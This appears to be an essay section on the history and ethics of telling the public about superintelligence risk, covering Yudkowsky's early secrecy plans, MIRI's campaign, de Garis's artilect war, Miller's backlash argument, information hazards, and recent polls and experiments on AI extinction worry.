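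But the comparison with teaching works only if people learn the rest while they can still act on it. A physics student has signed up for the course, knows that more is coming, and loses nothing by waiting a year for relativity, while a newspaper reader may not know that there is more to learn. Yudkowsky also wanted to hold back the most shocking topics until it was clear that people would discuss them anyway, and he hoped that the machine might arrive before the subject became a political issue. Voters who learned the rest only after that could not act on it.

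Another problem is that writers would apply the test themselves, and they are poor judges of how deceived a stranger will feel, especially when they are sure their cause is good. They could easily check by giving some people the short article and then the long one, and asking them whether the first was honest.

### The fear of looking ridiculous

Another, different reason for restraint is credibility. In 2009, two films were about to bring Kurzweil's version of the Singularity to a much larger audience. *The Singularity backlash* (2009), a blog post from that June, collected some early reactions. *Newsweek* wondered whether the Singularity was the next leap in human evolution or "just one man's midlife crisis writ large". The science fiction site io9 mocked the predictions produced by Kurzweil's "meat brain". The blogger thought Kurzweil's Singularity was unlikely, but worried that contempt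 for it would spread to the better-supported idea that technological change is accelerating.

Two unkind articles and their comment threads are weak evidence of a backlash. More criticism followed in 2010, after the *New York Times* described a nine-day, $15,000 course at Singularity University, whose best-known figure was Kurzweil. The Daily Grail's *Singularity Backlash* reports that the science writer John Horgan responded by attacking "Kurzweil's cult" in *Scientific American*. All of this criticism was ridicule, and it didn't stop anyone's research.

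*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post by a graduate student in mathematics, explained how ridicule might do harm. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The student suggested that a listener who finds a claim unbelievable half-consciously thinks less of the speaker, and then of whatever cause the speaker supports. Other people avoid the subject for fear of looking foolish by association. A speaker with low credibility can therefore make an audience less willing to think about existential risk, even if everything the speaker says is true.

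The student had in mind Yudkowsky, who had said that if a meteorite hit him, one colleague would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and that he knew of nobody else who could fully replace him. Most of the clever people the student knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. The student concluded that the Singularity Institute was doing more harm than good, and advised donors to withhold their money until its staff became more careful. Carl Shulman, another participant in these discussions, thought the Institute's overall effect was still positive.

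In February 2014 the student added a note retracting part of this. The student wrote that the post had relied on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the Institute, that the concerns, though legitimate, had mattered less than the student had believed, and that the criticisms no longer applied. The note did not retract the psychological argument, but the only evidence for that was the student's acquaintances and some agreement in the comments. One commenter, who took these risks seriously because of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, called the main point "if anything, an understatement" and said that things on LessWrong kept setting off "red flags".

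In 2000, Yudkowsky feared that people would believe in the Singularity and fight it, while the student feared that they would laugh and stop listening. The same advice can't solve both problems, because a sober professor with good slides will attract less mockery than a self-taught visionary but will also convince more people, including people who then want to stop the research. The student's advice was to make fewer grand claims about oneself, which is compatible with telling everyone about superintelligence.

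### How institutions handled the subject

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI listed public anxiety about AI among its reasons. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. In an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, its chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that predictions of utopia and of catastrophe both frighten people because both involve radical change. Some panelists thought outsiders had developed a sense of urgency, and the report gives Kurzweil's book and forthcoming film as examples.

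The panelists were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group studying these questions suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It also wanted more research on checking how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

This was reassurance rather than silence, and it passes the invariance test for panelists who believed it. But not all of them were equally comfortable. David McAllester, who chaired the group, later said that many people had supported the wording, but that he would not dismiss an AI "chain reaction" within a few decades. He was trying his hardest to make one happen. That would have surprised a member of the public who had heard only about "the overall comfort of scientists."

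In the January 2015 slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. An official campaign of reassurance in 2009 would have needed a correction by 2015, which would have somewhat damaged the credibility of the experts who ran it.

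Selman gave that talk at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held it from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organizers invited no press and, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, did not make the event public until it was over. Nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the reason as "candid and constructive discussions" and does not mention public panic. The founders of DeepMind attended, as did Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Vinge and Elon Musk. One session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

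The privacy was brief, as the organizers published the programme, the list of participants and many of the slides. The Future of Life Institute reported that the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *Wired* covered an open letter from the same effort, and Musk gave $10 million for research. This was a very mild form of staged disclosure, in which experts talked first and the public heard soon afterwards. It also seems to have helped with credibility, since newspapers could report on a group of prominent AI researchers instead of a single futurist.

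The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that the Institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had bought the Singularity Summit the previous month. Without that explanation, dropping a word that had drawn so much ridicule might look suspicious. Credibility did influence the choice of the new name. In the Institute's market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan".

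The Institute had been considering a change before the sale. *Suggest alternate names for the Singularity* describes a potential supporter who sent the Institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves, which the summary didn't mention. According to the post, most people since 2005 had taken "the singularity" to mean those curves. The Institute wanted to be understood, at least by the people it most wanted to reach, and it kept "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" in its mission statement. It was also moving money from outreach to research at about the same time. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) says it had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them.

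### Officials and experts first

Some people who want stricter rules for AI prefer to persuade officials and experts before trying to persuade the public. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made this case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, just before the publicity campaign for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His first objection is that the right policy keeps changing. A mass movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would by 2025 have been demanding something unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated demand in a week, but marchers may see that as betrayal. He also expected anger about jobs, inequality or big technology companies to take over the movement, because those causes are easier to rally around.

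Leicht's other worry is a new form of the credibility argument. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks public opposition to the ban worked because politicians believed it was genuine. If funders had visibly organized that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as fake. He also worries that the public would associate respectable researchers with the protesters' worst moments. He does not want to keep people uninformed. In a later reply to a reader, he called democratic engagement "clearly important" and said he objects to building it up strategically.

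Leaving the matter to experts and officials is risky because others are lobbying the officials too. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, point out that when voters don't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions decide it. They expect this to favour faster development, because the technology lobby is powerful and the administration in Washington is sympathetic. Leicht's approach therefore depends on safety experts being able to persuade officials, out of public view, against much richer opponents.

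ControlAI, a campaign group, also approaches lawmakers, but it doesn't soften its message. Gabriel Alfour, who originated the group's plan, complains in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that policy organizations worry too much about respectability, when most lawmakers and ordinary people have never heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder new to the field, reports that a three-person ControlAI team persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Politicians are unlikely to be at level 4, so the team's success counts against the two-level rule, at least for people whose job includes hearing alarming briefings from strangers.

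The founder would keep the extinction argument for parliamentarians, because a British trial found that extinction was the harm least likely to move people to act. With the public, campaigners would begin with issues such as chatbots that befriend children or data centres that use up local water and electricity. People who got involved for those reasons would learn about the larger dangers later. The plan resembles Yudkowsky's first-step document, except that the founder wants to stir up the public, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

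The founder's plan could pass the invariance test, since the harms to children are real and the founder seems to care about them. One line in the post is more worrying: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." A resident who came to a meeting about water bills, and later found that the organizers had counted them as a supporter of controls on superintelligence, might well feel used. The organizers could avoid this by mentioning their worry about superintelligence at the first meeting, though some residents would probably stop coming.

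## The case for telling everyone

Some people want to tell the whole public about superintelligence without waiting for officials or experts to hear first. Some of them want the public's consent, others want to warn people while there is time to act, and a few hope for the backlash that Yudkowsky feared in 2000. If the public consented, those who had asked for consent would have to accept that answer, but those counting on opposition would see it as a failure.

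### Asking for consent

Most of the commenters who argued with *Self-improving AGI* in 2011 favoured public debate. Their position comes down to a short argument:

1. Superintelligence would transform or end everybody's life, including the lives of people who want nothing to do with it.
2. A few people shouldn't impose a change like that on everyone else without asking.
3. Nobody can agree to something, or refuse it, without having heard of it.

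Somebody therefore has to tell the public. This argument doesn't require the public to be wise, and it works just as well if they decide against AGI. One commenter was comfortable with that outcome, and asked whether it wasn't better for people to know about AGI and "forbid it or put it under extremely intense scrutiny" than for some group to botch it in obscurity. Another proposal was to alarm people on purpose, so that voters would force governments to create the necessary institutions.

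The essay describes a single worldwide vote, which the builders would lose. Commenters doubted that there would be only one vote, and one of them insisted that a vote should follow a debate in which every side is heard. That commenter cited the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually wins over the other eleven. The film is fiction, as the commenter acknowledged, and real juries usually reach the verdict that the majority favored on the first ballot. Nuclear weapons are a better example of opinion changing, since, as another commenter pointed out, people were quite enthusiastic about them at first.

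Consent also depends on how people hear about the subject. The commenter who suggested letting representatives decide added that politicians would be easier to teach or bribe than the whole public because there are so few of them. A bribed politician's agreement isn't worth much, and consent is also weaker when campaigners have described only the dangers or only the cures.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a prominent demand for public consent. Its statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely, but it sets no threshold for buy-in. Delay also affects everyone, so it isn't a neutral option. Someone dying of a disease that a superintelligence might have cured never agreed to wait. Most people think it is worse to put strangers in danger than to fail to rescue them,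 so the builders still have more to justify, but an honest question to the public would have to mention the harm that waiting could do.

### De Garis and the artilect war

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, thought humanity would split over whether to build superintelligence and that the split would lead to war. He wanted publicity so that the argument would start early.

In *What If AI Succeeds?*, published in *AI Magazine*, de Garis (1989) called for a world conference on the "artilect debate". "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his word for a machine far more intelligent than people. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) compares AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, very few of whom, he says, thought hard about the consequences when they learned that the uranium atom could split. He doubted that a ban on the research would come in time,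 because enforcing it would require a world government. Until one existed, he expected each military power to continue the research for fear that the other side would build more intelligent robot soldiers.

De Garis called the people who want to build artilects Cosmists and the people who want to stop them Terrans. A later conference paper by de Garis, *The Artilect War*, adds the Cyborgs, who hope to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains, and describes how the war would come about:

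1. Household robots get cleverer every year, and the argument spreads from engineers to the general public.
2. Political parties form around it.
3. Alarm turns into panic. People assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories.
4. The Terrans decide to strike before the machines become too powerful to defeat. They would rather kill a few million Cosmists than lose billions of people.
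5. The Cosmists, who have been following the Terrans' arguments, are ready for them.

De Garis expected billions of deaths, a figure he got by extending a graph of the deaths in major wars, from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. The graph has only three data points, and no war since 1945 has come near its trend line. He also ended his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe us out. The votes usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60. People who attend a talk about godlike machines are a poor sample of humanity, so these votes are weak evidence of how evenly the rest of the world would split.

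In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay for Kurzweil's website, de Garis (2001) wrote that failing to create artilects would be a worse tragedy than human extinction, but that he did not want history to remember him as the "father of gigadeaths". A true Cosmist, he said, would keep quiet and get on with the work. He spoke up because he thought humanity should have the chance to stop artilects early if it wanted to. Yet his laboratory in Brussels was still designing an artificial brain with nearly 100 million artificial neurons, and he thought that for the next thirty years or so such machines would be too useful to suppress. By 2008 he was running a similar project in China.

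The Extropians knew of de Garis's prediction of violence before Yudkowsky wrote the *Plan*. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, had passed on a *Wired* interview with de Garis to their mailing list. The pseudonymous writer of 2011 also predicted violence but recommended secrecy, whereas de Garis thought silence would only waste time, since the robots would frighten people anyway. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he says this will happen before the machines get really smart.

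That is a decent reason to think silence would fail, but de Garis gives much less reason to think an early debate would prevent the war. He wrote in 2001 that he saw no way to avoid it. In his account, the Terrans attack because they understand the danger, so explaining it to them sooner might bring the attack forward. His practical aims were modest, such as getting philosophers to work on "artilect ethics" and persuading the ethicist Peter Singer to write a book about it. He also predicted that the debate would be on everyone's mind within a few years, but he was about two decades too early.

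### MIRI's public warning

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, wants publicity to help convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It stated this goal in a strategy document of May 2024 (MIRI 2024), after moving its priorities from technical research to policy and communications. It still hopes that humanity will build superintelligence one day, once people know how to do so safely.

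MIRI mainly addresses policymakers, but it also wants to reach the general public. Elected politicians like to please voters, so public calls for regulation make it more likely. But MIRI expects ordinary political bargaining to weaken a strict law until it is useless. It thinks legislators will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they believe that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". Its smaller request is for governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the controls and procedures they would need to halt dangerous work if they decided to.

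Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and to stay inside the Overton window, the range of ideas that mainstream politics treats as acceptable. MIRI replied that it wanted to "shatter" the window. It argued that plenty of organizations were already being diplomatic, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. It also thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, it argued that a mild message would not motivate drastic action. This last point seems right, because a legislator who hears that AI needs better testing will vote, at most, for better testing. The point about manipulation is less convincing, because a listener who has never heard of the problem may take a blunt prediction of human extinction for a stunt.

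MIRI's plan has layers, as Yudkowsky's did in 2000. Talk shows and social media would attract newcomers, who could then move on to books and websites for a fuller explanation. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted the first layer to be innocuous, but MIRI's first layer includes the death of everyone and leaves only the finer points for later. MIRI also asked people who had known about the danger for years, but had kept silent or talked only to other insiders, to try again with their friends and family.

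The plan included a short book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. It was on the *New York Times* bestseller list within three weeks of publication. Yudkowsky accepted in an interview for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) that it might put some people off. Someone had to say what was happening, he said, "and then see how the world responds". It did put some people off, including a *New York Times* reviewer who compared reading it to spending time with "the most annoying students you met in college". Albergotti found the book thought-provoking but was not convinced, partly because there seemed to be no way to disprove it.

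Scott Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with better connections. MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander is among those who prefer gradual measures, such as keeping AI companies honest, and who expect to win more public support once the danger is easier to see. He observes that both sides say what they believe, and that each also happens to think its own message is better public relations. Unless they have different audiences in mind, at least one side must be wrong about that.

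Alexander also describes an obstacle to blunt warnings. He says people hear many claims that would change everything if true, such as those about falling sperm counts or dying bees, and mostly wait to see what happens. Waiting has spared them a lot of needless upheaval, though it served them badly in the first weeks of COVID. If he is right, a reader could understand the book's argument, find no mistake in it and still do nothing.

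David Wood, who argued against silence in 2015, now thinks that warnings are essential but not enough. In *An audacious singularity analogy*, Wood (2025) argues that people who hear only "pause" or "sacrifice" will look for flaws in the argument, because they don't want to give up a possible cure for ageing. He compares this to climate change, where cheap clean energy means that nobody has to plead with people to go without. Campaigners could likewise point to safer kinds of AI that have no will of their own but can do much of the useful work. The comparison holds only if the safer machines are about as good as the dangerous ones, and Wood admits that it is hard even to draw the line between them.

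### Opposition as a brake

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that public hostility could delay AGI more than the harshest regulation. He was answering a contest question about how likely AGI was by 2043, and he thought that most forecasters had ignored the possibility of a moral backlash. He expected it to work like this:

1. Decades of films and novels have left most people with a latent fear of AI.
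2. Something real sets it off. It might be mass unemployment among lawyers and programmers, who would have the skills and the free time to organize. It might also be sexual uses of AI, or killings with hacked cars and drones.
3. People start to see AI as evil, and not merely as risky. Moral disgust is contagious, so it spreads to anyone who works on AI, pays for it or supplies it.
4. Researchers, who are used to being admired, leave for fields such as cybersecurity or video games. Investors sell their shares, and large companies get rid of their AI divisions to protect the rest of the business. Cloud providers, lawyers and even landlords turn AI customers away.
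5. Governments then find it easy to pass laws and agree treaties, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. Ordinary people help by reporting violators.

Miller ruled out violence, which he thought would discredit the cause. The essay took no position on whether a backlash would be good, but in the comments he hoped for enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades and not so much that anyone got hurt. A reader reasonably replied that nobody can control the amount of stigma that precisely.

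Most of the delay would come from the fourth step, and Miller's own examples cast some doubt on it. He says decades of stigma have given behaviour geneticists thick skins. They are still working, and tobacco and gambling companies still find investors. Miller expects AI researchers to give up more easily because they have never been hated. That may be true of many of them, but they are also paid extremely well to stay. By late 2026 the leading laboratories had no obvious trouble finding staff, money or computers. This doesn't refute Miller, who had allowed twenty years for the backlash.

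A commenter on the 2011 essay had made a similar case, writing that "the anti-AI crazies are a net benefit". The commenter argued that political pressure would slow down groups that might otherwise be "too quick and sloppy", and that engineers who expected objections might add safety features to address them. The commenter also expected managers to respond with some extra marketing.

Another participant supplied the reason for welcoming such pressure. A thousand attempts to build a friendly AI could fail and the next could still succeed, but a single unfriendly one would doom everybody. Let *L* be how much worse a catastrophic AI is than no AI at all, and *G* how much better a good AI is than no AI. If opposition lowers the chance of catastrophe by *a* and the chance of a good outcome by *b*, it is worth having when

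*a* × *L* > *b* × *G*.

The commenter thought *L* was far larger than *G*. If *L* is ten times *G*, opposition that lowers the risk by one percentage point is worthwhile even if it also lowers the chance of a good outcome by five points.

Yudkowsky would have rejected this calculation in 2000. He feared nanotechnology, so he did not think that "no AI" was a safe place to stop, and he would have seen Miller's brake on AI as sabotage.

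### Warnings that attract builders

The most serious objection to telling everyone is that some listeners will want to build an ultraintelligent machine. An ambitious engineer could take Good's argument as a reason to try.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. One kind is the attention hazard, where drawing attention to a potent idea increases the risk even though the idea is already public. Bostrom explains that someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and public discussion of one shows them where to look. Publicising Good's paper could therefore add to the risk even though anyone could already have read it in a library. Bostrom also considered that studying existential risks might do more harm than good, though he liked to believe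 that it helped on balance.

Bostrom was thinking mostly of enemies, but warnings about AI often attracted people who were trying to help. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called him "critical in the decision" to start that company. DeepMind's first funder was the investor Peter Thiel, a donor to the Singularity Institute, who met one of the founders at an Institute event. Jaan Tallinn, another Institute supporter, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind. Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear weapons, and co-founded OpenAI the following year. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worried about the risks of AI, directed $30 million to OpenAI.

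This is good evidence that people who talked about the dangers of superintelligence helped start two of the leading laboratories, but weaker evidence that their warnings were responsible. Around 2010 the Singularity Institute was still promoting the benefits of superintelligence along with the dangers, so either could have attracted an investor. Altman may have enjoyed praising a well-known critic of his work, which is a reason to discount his praise. We also can't know what would have happened without the warnings. Some people who take the risks seriously think that AGI would otherwise have come from a bank or an ordinary software company that cared less about safety. On that view, the warnings meant that more safety-conscious companies were building AGI, even if they also sped up its development.

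The history also counts against staged disclosure at least as much as against telling everyone. Thiel and Musk didn't need a bestseller to find out about superintelligence. They were the kind of rich, technically minded people Yudkowsky had planned to approach first. The truck drivers and churchgoers he wanted to leave until last were unlikely to found an AI company. Warning only investors and programmers therefore reaches most of the people who might build superintelligence, but very few of those who might object to it.

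Publicity in 2026 probably inspires few new laboratories, because anyone with the money to start one already knows that AI is important. The greater worry is that it might prompt governments to build superintelligence. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. The letter helped start the American effort to build an atomic bomb. MIRI's main audience is policymakers. A minister who believes its warning that superintelligence would be powerful, but not its warning that nobody could control it, has a strong reason to have it built.

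### Whom opposition slows down

Even people who want AI to slow down have to ask which developers a backlash would affect. Suppose two laboratories are equally likely to build the first superintelligence. The careful one would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless one 50%, so the overall risk is 30%. A backlash that delays both equally leaves the risk at 30%, unless they use the extra time to make their machines safer. The risk rises to 50% if the backlash drives out only the careful laboratory and falls to 10% if it drives out only the careless one. A ban that both obey reduces the risk to zero for as long as the ban lasts.

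Stigma seems likely to deter the wrong people, since it has most effect on those who care what others think of them. A researcher who resigns out of shame may leave a job open for someone who feels none. Secret projects would escape much of the pressure, as would projects in countries where the public has little influence. One of the 2011 commenters told opponents of openly declared projects to consider whether they were prepared to live in a world where only secretive ones existed. But careless companies have more accidents, which attract lawsuits and angry customers. If most of the anger came from such visible harms, it might fall on the careless companies.

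Shame tends to restrain careful developers more than careless ones. A law can bind both if someone enforces it everywhere, which is why MIRI asks for a worldwide shutdown rather than a boycott or an American law. Such a shutdown would work only if the governments with the best chance of being first to build a superintelligence agreed to stop trying.

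## Does hearing about superintelligence turn people against AI?

The case for silence assumes that many people who come to believe in superintelligence will oppose it. Yudkowsky was guessing when he assumed this in 2000, and *Self-improving AGI* relied on polls about evolution. Before people join a backlash, they have to hear about superintelligence, believe it could happen, decide it would be bad, and care enough to act. Researchers now have some direct evidence, but the experiments mostly measure belief and the polls mostly measure worry, and people can believe and worry without opposing superintelligence.

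### Experiments with warnings

Some critics think that warnings of extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

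Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table gives the estimated effects of the extinction headlines. *P* is the chance of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

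| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
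| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat readier to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is small, only 7% of the range, but the warning was also brief, at just five headlines. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which did not recur in the larger third study. People who had just read about extinction still thought immediate harms were more likely.

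Worry about extinction seems to add to people's existing worries about AI rather than replace them, which is bad news for anyone who fears a backlash. This applies to individuals, though, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, points out that talk of extinction could still divert funding or regulators' attention.

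Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about their feelings towards AI, their support for regulation and signing a petition for responsible AI. But the results in the article itself are about beliefs, so they don't settle whether the headlines turned anybody against AI.

A longer warning had more effect on newcomers. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 54 people didn't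 change their answer. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

The survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the urge to agree with a speaker in the room. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two people who ran the study. The audience was unusual too, since its median estimate before he spoke was about 50%, ten times the median that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey.

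The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. But agreeing with that statement doesn't make someone an opponent of AI, since the heads of the leading AI companies signed it in 2023 and kept developing AI.

Neither study followed up with its participants months later, and an experiment on a different subject is a reason not to assume that such effects last. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation with a chatbot during a survey moved people's views on universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 64th. When chatbots instead worked the same cause into people's ordinary use over eight weeks, without telling them, the researchers estimated a change of one percentage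 point in a vote and couldn't rule out zero.

The two tests differed in openness as well as length, so the small second effect doesn't prove that opinions drift back. But it does show that a survey can be a poor guide to what happens outside it. Worry about superintelligence might similarly fade once people return to their daily lives, or it might grow, because people who have heard one warning may notice the next piece of alarming news.

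A better experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a hopeful account of superintelligence, a frightening one, or an article about something else. They would then ask everyone whether they supported a ban, and ask again after six months. The hopeful account matters because Yudkowsky originally expected people to hate the promise of superintelligence, and neither the headlines nor the Harvard talk tested that.

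### Worry without rejection

Many Americans were already worried about AI before anyone gave them headlines to read. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that figure in mid-September. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

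The surveys asked different questions, so those numbers don't establish a rising trend. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% should answer "unlikely" to the first survey, but could still reasonably be very concerned in the last.

Most of the worried people want AI to slow down rather than stop. When Quinnipiac University offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards even if these delayed the technology. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held this view in an October AP-NORC poll.

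How alarming this is depends on the reader. In 2000, Yudkowsky opposed any delay, so he would have counted the 47% as opponents. An AI company that already wants safety standards could count many of them as allies. Even the 30% attached a condition to their answer, which is different from thinking it wrong to build such a machine at all. Some of them would presumably let development restart if they trusted the evaluation.

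People can expect AI to become very capable without opposing it. Anthropic's employees expect far more of AI than the American public does, and they are building it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026, using mostly the same questions. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

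People who think AI will end in disaster are less likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and some employees who come to think so leave. The survey also asked what people expected, not whether they approved, and a Nobel-level discovery falls well short of superintelligence. The comparison therefore can't show that belief makes people friendly to AI. But it does show that people can expect very capable AI without opposing it, and that what they expect AI to do to them probably matters more than how clever they expect it to be.

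Politics also seems to matter. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. More recently the figures were 61% and 44%. Conservatives lived through the same years of books, open letters and news reports as liberals, so more exposure doesn't always produce more fear. Conservatives may trust a Republican president who promotes AI, or liberals may have come to distrust the businessmen around him.

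### Jobs, electricity and data centres

People can dislike AI without having thought about superintelligence. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64% overall, followed by becoming mentally dependent on AI, at 56%. The most common hope was a cure for diseases such as cancer.

When Quinnipiac University asked which was more worrying, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. One AI expert surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise wrote that the most pressing risk at present was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Quinnipiac also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

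Opposition has had its clearest practical effect on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. *Q1 2026* (2026), a summary by Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks the protests, counts at least 75 American projects that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. These projects were worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as those blocked or delayed in all of 2025. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in six weeks, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. Data Center Watch (2026) counted 833 active opposition groups in 49 states. Fortune (2026) put the number at 396 at the end of 2025.

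The firm names energy, water, land use and the cost to electricity customers as the issues that drew in larger organizations. One resident quoted in Fortune complained that the bill for new infrastructure "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." The number of groups is a poor measure of their membership, and a delayed project may still go ahead. But no movement against superintelligence had stopped anything on this scale, and these groups had doubled in number months before the alarm of September 2026. Silence about the Singularity would have done little to prevent this opposition, because people who live near a data centre can see it and read their electricity bills.

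Worry about superintelligence could still be part of why people oppose data centres. Another article in Fortune (2026) reports that only 8% of Americans who oppose them live near one. The other 92% may worry that a distant data centre will raise their electricity prices, or that one will be built in their town next. Or they may dislike AI in general and oppose data centres because a county council can block them.

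The fear of losing a job is also hard to separate from the idea of superintelligence. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong among the public and Anthropic's staff. A superintelligent machine would be better than people at nearly everything, including their jobs. Someone who learns about superintelligence could therefore come to oppose AI because of their salary, without worrying about extinction, and a pollster would record their concern as "jobs".

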